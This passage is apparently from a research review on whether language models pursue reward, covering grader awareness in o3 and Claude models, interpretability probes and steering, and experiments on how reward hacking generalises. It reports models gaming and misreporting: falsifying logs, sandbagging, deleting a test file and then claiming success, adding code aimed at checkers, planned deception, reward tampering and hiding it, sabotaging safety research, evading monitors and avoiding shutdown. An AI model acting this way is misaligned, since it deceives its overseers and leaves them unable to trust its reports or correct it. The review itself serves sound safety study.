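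More thought about oversight did not make the model behave better or worse overall. In another test, the model fills in a private survey that will help decide its powers in a later deployment. It then has to give a copy of its answers to a safety board, which will refuse upgrades if they seem too power-seeking. Later checkpoints reasoned about a wider range of things the test might reward, and more about who might check. The rate of misaligned actions, such as giving the board altered answers, fluctuated but ended close to where it began.

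Some training experiments produce a misaligned persona, in which a model starts to talk like a villain. The researchers also looked for such a persona and found none. Late checkpoints did act on their guesses in one visible way, by searching the test environment for the grader they assumed was there.

### Safety training had uneven effects

After this stretch, o3 went through the rest of its training, including safety training, before release. OpenAI compared a late checkpoint from the capabilities stretch with the released model on individual tests:

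| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released o3 | Misaligned actions, late checkpoint | Misaligned actions, released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible programming task | 62.1% | 58.3% | – | – |
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Sandbagging | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

On the programming task, metagaming hardly changed. A model can pass safety training by working out what the safety tests reward, without adopting the values behind them. If it guesses wrong and loses reward, a small correction to its guess may be easier to learn than a different way of making decisions.

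In the log test, the model almost stopped falsifying logs and almost stopped writing about graders. It may have learned to keep honest logs for the reasons its developers intended, or to stop writing down thoughts that it still has. When OpenAI published the study, it was still working on a way to tell which had happened.

On the sandbagging test, rates of metagaming and sandbagging both rose. The researchers think the released model held back at least partly because of how a high score would affect its deployment or abilities. That is a concern about consequences stated in the scenario, so the two increases needn't have the same cause. The table also can't separate the effect of safety training from the effects of other changes between the two versions.

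In real use, the rates are far lower. Metagaming appeared in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. The samples came from different models and the rates count different units, so they can't show which product has more metagaming. Both rates include only flagged cases that a person then confirmed. The model showed no awareness in any of these cases that it was in real use.

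Part of the gap comes from differences in the requests. The o3 checkpoints wrote a great deal about graders when asked to fix bugs in a codebase, and almost nothing about them on very simple programming problems or single questions in a chat. The alignment tests apply the kind of pressure that leads a model to reason about what someone is checking. A rate of 60% in one of these tests is therefore weak evidence about the rate in ordinary conversations.

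### Reading what a model does not write

At every token, each layer of a network produces a list of numbers called activations. They encode what the network has computed so far, only some of which appears in the chain of thought. Anthropic has used three kinds of tool to search activations for representations of graders, and reports the results in system cards, the documents that developers publish with new models.

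The simplest tool is a probe. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, explains how to build one from a pair of prompts. One prompt is "The Assistant is writing code:" and the other adds that the code comes from a training episode and will be graded. Subtracting the activations at the end of the first prompt from those at the end of the second gives a direction $v$ that roughly stands for grading. If $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$ of a real transcript, and $\bar h$ is the average over all the tokens collected, the probe's score is

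$$s_t = \frac{(h_t - \bar h) \cdot v}{\lVert h_t - \bar h \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

This is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. It is close to 1 if the activation differs from the average in the same way that the graded prompt differs from the plain one. Researchers can probe only for ideas they have thought of, and a probe also responds to anything else that distinguishes the two prompts.

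A sparse autoencoder splits activations into many features, each of which ideally stands for one recognisable idea. Anthropic also tried to measure grader awareness with sparse autoencoders, but could not. It suspects that grader awareness is too complex for the features its autoencoders had learned, or that its way of interpreting the features was inadequate.

Most of the findings therefore rest on natural language autoencoders (NLAs). One part of an NLA, the activation verbaliser, turns the activation at a single token into a short English description. Another part tries to rebuild the activation from that description, so the description has to carry information about the activation, but it can also contain details that the verbaliser made up. Even an accurate description shows only that the model associates its situation with an idea, and Anthropic cautions that this doesn't establish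 that the model is reasoning about the idea or acting on it.

### Two silent cases

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes two training transcripts in which the model seemed to think about a grader without writing about one. In the first, the task prohibited macros, Python and scripts. The model used macros anyway, and at the top of its script it set a variable called `No_macro_used` to "True", which the rest of the script never used. The verbaliser described the activations on these tokens as a compliance marker meant for potential checkers, and as a trick to hide the script's intent.

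In this case the behaviour supports the interpretation. A variable that does nothing in the program can only affect someone or something that reads the code. It would be hard to explain why the model added it unless it had learned to write for a checker, though it could have learned this as a habit.

In the other transcript, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke a different test that had been passing. The model deleted the file containing that test, on the grounds that removing a file is not modifying one, and later reported success without mentioning the deletion. It never wrote about grading, but grading came up in the verbaliser's descriptions of about 10% of the tokens, and some of those descriptions included a worry about being penalised for deleting tests. According to the prompt, most of the reward would come from making the failing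 tests pass, so it isn't surprising that the model was thinking about grading.

Anthropic called the phenomenon rare and did not test whether these thoughts affected what the model did.

### How common are silent thoughts about graders?

In May, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 gave a first estimate of how often the model reasons silently about grading. Anthropic took tens of thousands of episodes from across the model's reinforcement learning and picked fifty random tokens from the model's output in each. An NLA described the activation at each token, and a classifier based on Claude judged whether the description reflected reasoning about a grader or a scoring rubric. In about 5% of episodes, the classifier found such reasoning even though the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

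Another classifier looked for exploitative awareness, in which the model seems to adapt its behaviour to game the grader instead of doing what the task intends, and found it in 0.5% of episodes. This figure includes episodes whose prompts did mention grading, and Anthropic thinks many of the cases may be fairly harmless. A review of what the model wrote during training found that in about 0.1% of episodes, the model speculated in its visible reasoning about satisfying a grader in ways that departed from the stated task.

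The 5% includes any passing thought that a grader exists, while the 0.1% counts only speculation that strays from the task, so the two figures don't show that the chain of thought reveals one grader-related thought in fifty. The exploitative rate of 0.5% is a closer match for the 0.1%, but even that comparison is loose because the two reviews used different definitions and methods.

Small errors could also account for a lot of the 5%. Suppose the NLA and the classifier together wrongly report a grader at one token in a thousand, that these errors are independent, and that one such token is enough to flag an episode. With fifty tokens per episode, the share flagged by mistake would be

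$$1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 4.9\%$$

Such an error rate is plausible. When Anthropic used a similar method to look for silent evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview, it also checked 465 of its employees' real coding sessions, which were not evaluations. It found signs of evaluation awareness in seven of about 2,700 turns, or 0.3%. In some of those turns, the model may have wrongly suspected that it was being evaluated, and a thought about evaluation differs somewhat from a thought about a grader. Still, a per-token error rate even half as high could produce the whole 5%.

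The method also misses some episodes in which the model thinks about its grader. If a model does so at only 1% of its tokens, a sample of fifty random tokens will include none of them in about 60% of episodes. Anthropic believes the 5% could be an underestimate and doesn't trust the method to give precise rates. The figure is also an average over training, so it may not describe the model that people ended up using.

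### Where the thoughts appear

In June, Anthropic examined the coding part of the training of a version of Mythos 5 and found that silent grader awareness was concentrated in certain environments. Random errors should instead turn up at about the same rate everywhere. Anthropic had sorted the environments by how easily a model might raise its score by exploiting a grader that is itself a model. Awareness was considerably more common where that risk was high, and exploitative awareness appeared almost only there. Most of the awareness was instead nominal, Anthropic's term for cases where the description merely notes that a grader exists.

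The classifier that made the final judgement had a summary of each training environment, which could have made it more likely to find grader awareness where a model did the grading. The probes don't involve that classifier, and they too gave higher scores in the high-risk environments than in the low-risk ones. Within the high-risk environments, they gave higher scores to the transcripts that the NLA method had marked as grader-aware. The two methods' agreement on both comparisons is good evidence that the activations contain something related to grading, though neither method can measure exactly how often they do.

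Anthropic also compared snapshots from different points in training. In the high-risk environments, both nominal and exploitative awareness became more common, and nominal awareness increased more. A separate monitor read only the chain of thought and looked for references to guidelines or instructions that the task did not contain, which can be a sign that the model is imagining a grader. It also flagged more episodes in later snapshots, though far fewer than the NLA method did.

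Like the o3 study, this one found that thoughts about graders increase during reinforcement learning, though it used a different method and another company's model. Anthropic studied a version of Mythos 5 that differs in important ways from the released one, and is not confident that the released version would show the same trend. It found little grader awareness in transcripts of the model's real use inside the company.

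### Suppressing the thought

None of this shows that the thoughts affect the model's behavior. To test this, Anthropic used steering, which means adding or subtracting a direction in the activations while the model runs. The researchers built three directions from pairs of prompts, much like the probes. One contrasted plain coding with coding that will be graded, and the other two contrasted plain coding with coding that exploits a language model acting as judge. They subtracted each direction at every layer, weakly enough that the quality of the model's output barely dropped. As a control, they did the same with a direction built from two sentences about a train arriving at and leaving a station.

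They then gave the steered model tasks from the high-risk environments and counted three common habits in its messages to users: presenting small decisions as judgement calls, drawing attention to its own good conduct, and announcing that it was following the user's instructions. All three became less common when the researchers suppressed grader awareness. The reward the model earned for its graded behaviour also fell, most of all with the most specific of the three directions.

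So in these environments, something connected with the idea of a grader caused the model to write in ways that graders liked. It mainly affected presentation. The researchers did not measure other effects, but they found that the content of the solutions and the approach to the task mostly stayed the same, and they saw no serious increase in misaligned behaviour. In Anthropic's view, some of these habits aren't desirable, so losing them does little harm.

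A second experiment suggests that awareness of the grader doesn't fully explain the three habits. The researchers edited training prompts to look more like real use, by making the user's message more realistic and swapping in parts of the software that surrounds a deployed model. The habits became less common and the reward fell again, but grader awareness, as measured by the NLA, fell only modestly. If that awareness were the whole cause, the habits should have fallen only modestly too. Some of what seems like an effort to please the grader may therefore be a habit triggered by the look of training prompts.

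Grader awareness raises two worries. First, a model might learn to behave well only when it expects a grader, so that the good behaviour fades in real use. The steering experiment gives some support to this, at least for style. Second, a model might become generally willing to exploit whatever measures its success. Anthropic has no direct evidence for or against this, and says that a proper test would be to strengthen the grader direction and see whether the model becomes more exploitative.

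Suppressing evaluation awareness, a related idea, has had larger effects. When Anthropic used steering to suppress it in an earlier snapshot of Opus 4.8 during simulated conversations, the model more often deceived people unprompted, left out important information and cooperated with misuse. But steering with unrelated directions also increased overall misbehaviour, though by less, and steering at this strength visibly damaged the model's output. Some of the increase may therefore come from disturbing the network rather than from removing any particular thought.

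This kind of steering worked even less well for OpenAI, which built directions from the contrast between evaluation and deployment and applied them to a late checkpoint and to the released o3. Steering improved the model's behavior in some tests and worsened it in others. In some cases, steering towards either "evaluation" or "deployment" stopped the misaligned action. Opposite pushes should not have the same effect if the direction represents the model's belief about which setting it is in. The researchers concluded that o3 probably does not rely on this contrast, which fits with its habit of using "evaluation" and "training" almost interchangeably.

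### Thinking of a grader and serving it

By July, silent thoughts about graders were a familiar finding. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists them first among the patterns found in its NLA review, but gives no rate. The review covered mostly transcripts that other monitors had flagged as concerning, largely from an early snapshot of the model, so a rate would have been a poor estimate of how often the final model has such thoughts.

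One of its examples is an expense audit whose prompt did not mention grading. The model noticed that a single receipt broke several overlapping rules, so adding up the charges would count it twice. It wrote that it would include both charges and add a note about the overlap. The NLA's descriptions at those tokens included "maybe the grader is lenient" and "the grader likely won't care". The final report gave the double-counted total and left out the note.

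The model may have dropped the note because it expected the grader not to penalize the omission, which is the most obvious explanation. It could also have forgotten the note, as models sometimes do with small promises in a long task, in which case the thought about the grader had no effect. Or the lenient grader could be an error in the NLA's output, and the model may not have been thinking about one. A transcript can't show which explanation is right, but an experiment that changed the model's beliefs about the grader could.

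Thinking about a grader can also lead a model to turn down reward. Among 350 transcripts of Opus 5 on cybersecurity and AI research tests, Anthropic found sixteen in which the model discovered a way to score more points and decided not to use it. It reasoned that this would be gaming the test, or that the extra points would mean nothing. A count of grader-related thoughts would group these transcripts with the expense audit, although in these the model chose the task over the score.

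A model can also do what a grader rewards without thinking about the grader. If it reasoned its way to a trick early in training, it may later perform the trick out of habit, with no trace of a grader in its words or activations for the monitors described here to detect.

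## Does a model act differently when its beliefs about the grader change?

When the same answer would satisfy both the user and the grader, a model's answers and chain of thought can't reliably show which one it is trying to satisfy. To find out, researchers have to change what the model believes about the grader, much as psychologists changed the value of the rats' food.

In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI published an experiment in which they gave copies of the same model opposite beliefs about what its grader rewards. They mainly tested checkpoints from the part of o3's training focused on capabilities, during which metagaming had increased.

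### Why not just tell the model?

Højmark and colleagues also tried changing the model's beliefs about the grader in the simplest way, by stating the grader's preferences in the prompt. They added a note to short Python problems saying that the grader preferred one coding style and another party preferred the opposite, then swapped the preferences. Both early and late o3 checkpoints tended to use the style that the note attributed to the grader.

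The size of the effect depended on where the note appeared in the prompt. With GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, adding one line that hinted at a hidden task changed gaps of 19 and 40 percentage points in the grader's favour to gaps of 9 and 5 points against it. One GPT-5.5 transcript raised the possibility that the note was a trap to see if the model would choose grading over OpenAI. A model that reasons this way may still be trying to please a grader, whoever it imagines is running the test, so its choice against the grader in the note isn't evidence that it doesn't seek reward.

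The prompt method also showed no consistent increase from the early checkpoint to the late one. Højmark and colleagues count this against the method, partly because they expected reward-seeking to increase. The method's instability across prompts is a better reason to doubt it, since a sound measurement can contradict the hypothesis. The late checkpoint was also worse at following prompt instructions in general, which would make it respond less to any note.

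### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The researchers used synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on invented articles that treat some claim as true. The evaluation prompt then leaves out what the grader prefers, so the model has no stated conflict to recognise as a test.

The claims concerned three choices of Python style: building a list with a list comprehension (a single expression) or a loop, using double or single quotation marks, and catching errors or letting the program fail. None of these affects whether ordinary code works, so a model has little reason to switch unless it cares who prefers each style. The documents attributed preferences to four "authorities": an automated OpenAI code grader, the developers who use language models, OpenAI's leadership, and a fictional EU law. The law served as a control because the researchers expected it to influence a model's code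 the least.

For each authority and preference, a language model wrote about 4,600 documents, or some 10 million tokens. In one, a training manual, the EU's aviation safety agency insists on for-loops. The documents describe what the authorities want but never show an AI acting on those preferences, so that a model trained on them couldn't simply copy behaviour it had read about.

Teaching a model what one authority wanted at a time didn't work, because the model could infer that other authorities would want the same thing. Højmark and colleagues call this belief transfer. In an early trial, they trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that an EU law favoured list comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership would want to comply with the law, so it wrote comprehensions. Similarly, a model that only wants to help users might learn that graders reward comprehensions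 and infer that users like them too. To block belief transfer, the researchers taught each copy of the model about two authorities that wanted opposite things.

### The grader gap

Let $f$ be a feature such as using list comprehensions, and $\neg f$ its alternative. One copy of the model learns that the grader $G$ prefers $f$ and that a rival authority $D$ prefers $\neg f$. The other copy learns the reverse. If $R$ is the share of a copy's answers that show $f$, then

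$$\text{grader gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Suppose the first copy writes comprehensions in 70% of its answers and the second in 30%. The gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. If the original model already had a tendency to write comprehensions, it would raise both rates and largely cancel out. A model that followed the rival instead would have a negative gap. A gap near zero could mean the model ignores both authorities or gives them equal weight.

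A rate that starts near 0% or 100% has little room to move, so the researchers report most of their results in log-odds, replacing each rate $R$ with $\log\frac{R}{1-R}$. In the example, the rates become 0.85 and −0.85, a gap of about 1.7. On this scale, a move from 89% to 99% is about six times as large as one from 50% to 60%.

### What changed as o3 trained

Højmark and colleagues tested four o3 checkpoints, from early to late. They finetuned 36 copies of each, one for each combination of six pairs of authorities, three style features and two directions. Every copy wrote code for 14 kinds of task. Ten of these placed the coding inside a dilemma, such as whether to falsify an airline's compliance report, but they scored only the style of the code.

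Averaged over all tasks, the gap between the grader and each of its three rivals grew in the grader's favour during training. The estimated probability that the gap was larger at the late checkpoint than at the early one was above 99.9% for each rival. The gaps between pairs of other authorities changed much less. If training had merely made o3 more responsive to whatever its documents said, those gaps should have grown as well. One of them, between users and EU law, probably did grow (98% probability), but only slightly.

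The trend was clear on the short Python problems and on a task about keeping a promise, but much weaker on longer programming exercises. On a task that combined coding with a moral dilemma, the gap between the grader and users probably shrank.

A rival explanation is that later checkpoints were better at recalling the documents. Among the longest fifth of the chains of thought on the ten dilemma tasks, the share that mentioned the implanted preferences rose from about 1% at the early checkpoint to 11% at the late one. The gap still grew when the researchers counted only rollouts that recalled the preferences correctly. But this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's rollouts on any of those ten tasks, so the check is weak.

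Another concern is that the checkpoints wrote almost exclusively about the grader's preferences on the four tasks where the researchers broke this down. In many rollouts, o3 may have recalled only the grader's preferences, rather than weighing them against the user's and choosing the grader's. It had learned both, since every checkpoint could usually say what each authority preferred when asked directly.

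Højmark and colleagues argue that models recall best whatever they care about. Their leadership-pleasing model correctly stated the EU law's preference only 27% of the time after learning it alongside a rival preference of the leadership's, but every time after learning from the same EU documents alone. Selective recall could therefore be part of how reward-seeking works. It could also arise if o3 had come to associate code more closely with graders than with users or company executives. The researchers suggest setting the grader against an authority just as closely tied to code, such as Python's official style guide, but haven't yet done so.

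### A promise the model could break

Quotation marks don't matter much, so the researchers also tested honesty. In one task, the model needs a particular file-editing tool to finish its programming work, and using the tool requires administrator rights. To get those rights, it has to promise a supervisor that it will never use the tool. One set of documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other set reversed the two.

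| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified a regulatory report.

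The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents. Learning that the grader rewards finishing therefore didn't make it more dishonest, but learning that the grader rewards honesty almost stopped it from breaking the promise. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting point, probably because both repeatedly mentioned honesty and promises. At the late checkpoint, these mentions seem to have lowered the rate only when the documents said that the grader rewards honesty.

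In one transcript, which the researchers chose for effect, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It considered whether the task might be testing for that and concluded that its grader would probably just run unit tests. It then made the promise while planning to break it, which it called "explicit deception" in its reasoning.

This is stronger evidence than a count of grader-related thoughts, because the two late copies started from the same weights and differed only in the documents they had been given. However, those documents described dilemmas much like this one, so they gave the models fairly direct information about what the grader would reward here. The result doesn't show that o3 would work out what a grader would reward as well without such documents.

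### Models with known aims

Nobody knows the right answer for o3 in advance, so Højmark and colleagues also tested their method on models whose aims they thought they knew. They finetuned three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the intended authority for all three. When the feature was list comprehensions, the grader-pleasing model showed an 81-point gap in favor of the grader over users.

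The results for the user-pleasing model were less convincing, because it still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four kinds of task. The researchers attribute this to the model itself, which had learned its role less well than the other two and had started out leaning towards the grader. It leaned more towards users than the original gpt-oss-120b on all four kinds of task, so the method detected the direction of the change.

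Redwood Research supplied a more independent check. It had used reinforcement learning to train two models on coding tasks, and both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. Højmark and colleagues measured each one alongside its unmodified original, averaging the grader's gaps over the three rivals:

| Model | Average grader gap, original | Average grader gap, after reward-hacking training |
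|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

These figures are for list comprehensions on short Python problems. Redwood had separately reported that its gpt-oss-120b model developed a stronger tendency to reward hack than Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and reasoned about reward more openly. The gaps are consistent with that impression. But on the promise-keeping task, the Kimi model showed no clear increase.

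*11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a follow-up from the same project, points out that each of these checks shows only whether the method recovered the expected answer. The checks give some confidence that a larger gap means more reward-seeking, but not that a gap twice as large means twice as much. The follow-up suggests building models whose loyalties researchers can adjust by degrees, which would let them predict how much the gap should change.

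### A number game with a reward hint

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a much simpler test on the same stretch of o3's training. The prompt asks for an even number, but another field in the prompt hints that an odd number will earn reward. The researchers call the share of odd answers the gaming rate. They designed the game to avoid elaborate scenarios that the model might not treat as real.

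To test whether the model followed the hint only because it looked important, the researchers renamed the field. The model didn't pursue the number when the field was called "cost" or "loss", but increasingly did when it was called "score" or "grade". Rewording the instructions changed the gaming rate considerably, but across these rewordings the late checkpoint still followed the hint more often than both the early checkpoint and OpenAI's released o3.

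When the researchers wrote the hint in Brainfuck, a notoriously hard-to-read programming language made of eight punctuation marks, the late checkpoint decoded it by reasoning alone and then followed it. In some versions of the prompt, the researchers stated that following the hint would be misaligned and that the developers didn't want it, but the late checkpoint sometimes followed it anyway. It also sometimes followed the hint when they warned that checks were almost certain, or that a person would read its reasoning if it disobeyed. In some of these cases, it concluded that the threat was a bluff because the dataset was too large for anyone to review.

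The game takes place entirely in the prompt, so it has the weakness that led Højmark and colleagues to use documents. A model could reasonably be unsure whether the instruction or the hint expresses what the prompt's author wants. The explicit warnings make that confusion much less plausible. Even so, *A Toy Environment* cautions that its results show which interpretation a model favours, and that no one can assume the model believes the prompt's statements about rewards. Højmark and colleagues also ran five other prompt-based tests, including a similar number game. The early checkpoint scored higher on two, the late checkpoint scored higher on two, and they tied on the fifth.

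Released o3 gamed less often than the late checkpoint, and unlike the checkpoint it had gone through safety training. In the comments on the post, one reader thought the training had probably reduced the behaviour mostly for the right reasons, since OpenAI was unlikely to have trained on games like this one. One of the post's authors replied that released o3 still hacks rewards in real use and that, when it declines the hint, it writes at length about being in an alignment test. The author was willing to bet that this awareness explains much of the improvement, but hadn't tested this by resampling the model's reasoning to see whether those thoughts change its answer.

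Both could be partly right. Something changed between the late checkpoint and release that lowered the rate, but the lower rate alone can't establish whether released o3 cares less about reward or has learned that this grader rewards refusal.

### Objections and replies

Some readers objected that the implanted preferences are too strange. Real executives don't issue policies on quotation marks, but a code grader might well check for them, so a model might believe the documents about graders more readily. Højmark and colleagues chose trivial preferences so that a model would have no other reason to follow them. When they asked the early and late checkpoints to rate how realistic the documents seemed, the late checkpoint rated them slightly less realistic, by a similar amount for every authority. They acknowledge that such ratings may be weak evidence of what a model absorbs in training. The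 objection about strangeness applies less to the honesty test, because a company's leadership might really demand honesty.

A second objection is that the o3 checkpoints had no safety training, which might have taught the model to put its developer first. The result for the original gpt-oss-120b partly addresses this, because OpenAI had given that model safety training before release and it still leaned towards the grader by 33 points. But the result doesn't show how much larger the gap would have been without that training. Measuring the released o3 in the same way as its earlier checkpoints would be more informative.

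The gap also compares the grader only with three rivals that the researchers picked. Others, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, might influence o3 more than any of them. Højmark and colleagues accept this, and add that an accidental difference between the sets of documents could distort the size of a gap but not its change between checkpoints, because every checkpoint was given the same documents. This is true only if the difference affects all the checkpoints equally. If longer training on code made documents about graders easier to recall, the gap would grow for that reason too.

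The finetuning might change more than the intended belief. Suppose a safety-trained model learns an administrator's password from invented documents and then uses it to break out of its developer's systems. *11 open empirical problems* notes that this would be weak evidence about the original model, because the finetuning might have undone some of its safety training. In another experiment by the same group, documents taught Kimi K2.5 that developers would make it unlearn things if it scored too well on a test. Sometimes the model concluded that they had already done so, and did badly because it thought it was no longer capable enough. The researchers haven't broadly compared how their models respond to unrelated prompts before and after finetuning, which could reveal such side effects.

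Measuring a new model would be harder still. The researchers had to adjust their documents and training many times before the implanted beliefs reliably affected behaviour, so if a new model showed no gap, it might only mean that the model didn't recall what it had read. A more capable model might also realise that the documents weren't genuine. Højmark and colleagues searched about 80,000 rollouts for signs of this and found one, in which a reward-hacking model wrote that its information about graders might be a red herring. This search can't detect doubts that a model doesn't write down.

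## Does learning to exploit rewards turn into a wider pursuit of reward?

Current models differ widely in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security startup Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

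Cheating here covers more than fooling a scorer. In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

Rates of reward hacking also depend heavily on the task. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a finding by the evaluator METR that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack about 80% of the time on an early version of one coding test. A model that rarely hacks may still take its grader into account. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a model that decides against hard-coding test outputs only because a grader would probably catch it.

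Suppose training rewards a model for hard-coding the outputs that a flawed test checks for. The model might learn only that trick and repeat it wherever the tests look similar. It might learn to aim for a high score, and look for whatever a new grader will accept. Or it might come to act as the sort of AI that cheats, and misbehave even where nothing is scored. All three would look the same on the original task, so researchers have to test the model in other settings to tell them apart.

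### From flattery to the reward code

Denison and colleagues ran the first controlled test of this kind in Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024). They trained a model on a series of tasks in which cheating earned reward and became more serious at each stage. Early on, the model earned reward by echoing a user's political views. Later, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. Finally, the researchers gave it access to a copy of its own training code, including the part that computed its reward, but never trained it on this last task.

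The model edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials (0.14%), and in seven of those it also tried to hide the edit. A model trained only to be helpful never tried to edit its reward in 100,000 trials. Its true rate is therefore very probably below 0.003%, which would mean the earlier tasks raised the rate at least 45-fold.

People on both sides of the dispute over whether models pursue reward cite this experiment. Those who expect models to do so point out that the model tampered without being trained to. Turner points out that it rarely tampered, even though the researchers had rewarded dishonesty, told the model it was in training and given it a private scratchpad to plan in.

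Denison and colleagues also retrained the model not to flatter users, which substantially reduced reward tampering but did not eliminate it. Flattering someone and editing a program have no steps in common, so it is hard to explain why training against one reduced the other if the model had only learned separate tricks. But the result doesn't show whether the model aims for high scores or has become generally dishonest, since either could lead it to flatter users and edit its reward.

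### Cheating in production coding tasks

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, moved the test to coding environments that Anthropic had used to train real models. They first told a model about a few exploits, through invented documents or in the prompt. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks where those exploits worked, and it learned to use them.

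The model's behaviour worsened on unrelated tests at about the same point in training. When the researchers asked it simple questions about its goals, about half of its answers involved reasoning about hiding its real aims. When they gave it work on a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) report in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* that the invented documents about the exploits did not raise the model's misalignment scores on their own.

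Sabotaging safety research doesn't raise a model's score on a coding test, so these results fit a change in the model's character better than an aim of scoring well. The misbehaviour also spread much less when the training prompt said that exploits were allowed, which supports the same explanation. A model that takes a permitted shortcut has less reason to treat itself as a cheat, although it has had just as much practice at scoring well.

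In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) finetuned models on about a thousand examples of harmless cheating, such as stuffing a poem with words that a crude scoring rule counts. Afterwards, the models preferred graders who knew less about the subject, and when they could write their own reward function, they wrote one that gave the maximum. Those choices are consistent with pursuing a high score. But GPT-4.1 also wrote fantasies about becoming a dictator and tried to avoid being shut down, which no scoring rule in the examples would have rewarded. Because the models learned from finished examples of cheating, the experiment shows how cheating generalises once learned, but not whether policy-gradient training would teach models to cheat.

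### Why chat training left the agent unchanged

Anthropic tried to correct its hacking model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward reflects people's judgements of the model's answers. Rogero reports that this removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. In the earlier experiment, Denison and colleagues added similar harmlessness training to their series of tasks and found no significant change in tampering. Ordinary safety training worked much better for Hu and colleagues, but most of their models had only read about hacking and had never been rewarded for it.

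Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, offers an explanation based on incentives. An agent earns reward for completing a mission and loses some whenever an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Suppose that breaking the rule raises its chance of success from 50% to 90%, that success earns 1, and that getting caught costs 2. If the monitor catches violations with probability $q$, breaking the rule changes the expected reward by

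$$0.9 - 0.5 - 2q = 0.4 - 2q$$

The expected gain from a violation is positive as long as the monitor catches fewer than one violation in five. Training can then teach the agent to treat the rule as an obstacle. It can also teach the agent to evade the monitor, which lowers the detection rate $q$ and increases the expected gain further.

Safety training in other settings does not necessarily change this. If the agent can tell a safety exercise from a mission, it can learn to earn full reward in both by following the rule in the exercise and breaking it on the mission. Baum's argument would explain the improvement in chats without any general change in the model's aims. It would apply equally to a model that had only learned different habits for different kinds of prompt.

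### Weaker effects in open models

Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the MacDiarmid experiment on open models, with three exploits and public coding problems. When they described the exploits in the prompt, all four models learned to use them. When they described them in documents instead, two Olmo 3 models learned to use them, but two of OpenAI's gpt-oss models did not.

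The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. These are the rates for the Olmo models that learned from documents:

| Model and run | Average over six misalignment tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

In the first run, the framing test accounts for more than four-fifths of the average, but a model with a thoroughly bad character should have done badly on more of the tests. The 7B model's average is also hard to interpret, because a copy trained on the same problems with the exploits disabled drifted slightly towards misalignment too. Unlike Anthropic's model, two of the four open models became more misaligned just from reading the documents. The researchers' judge counted only clearly malicious answers,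 a stricter standard than Anthropic's, so their rates will tend to be lower for the same behaviour.

One reader of the post downloaded a trained model, deleted its chain of thought and had it write only the final answer. Without its reasoning, the model could no longer solve the problem, but it still used the exploit in all 20 samples. That looks much more like a habit than a decision about how to satisfy a grader.

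The researchers suggest that memorising each exploit may have been easiest because there were only three to learn. A larger variety might have pushed the models towards a general strategy of looking for exploits. This applies the diversity hypothesis to flaws in the graders instead of to the tasks.

### Which tricks carry over?

In *Investigating reward hacking*, the nonprofit research group EleutherAI tested how exploits transfer to graders with unfamiliar flaws. The group built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable grader, finetuned models on examples of 13 kinds, and tested them on the other 13.

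Qwen 3 32B and gpt-oss-20b each found about 35% of the new kinds of exploit when the prompt asked them to look for exploits. Without that request, gpt-oss-20b still used about 25%, while Qwen 3 32B used less than 5%. Memorised tricks would not have helped gpt-oss-20b with graders it had never seen. But finetuning mostly made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find if asked, so it changed their inclinations more than their abilities.

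EleutherAI had first tried to produce reward hacking by training smaller Qwen models with reinforcement learning. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits.

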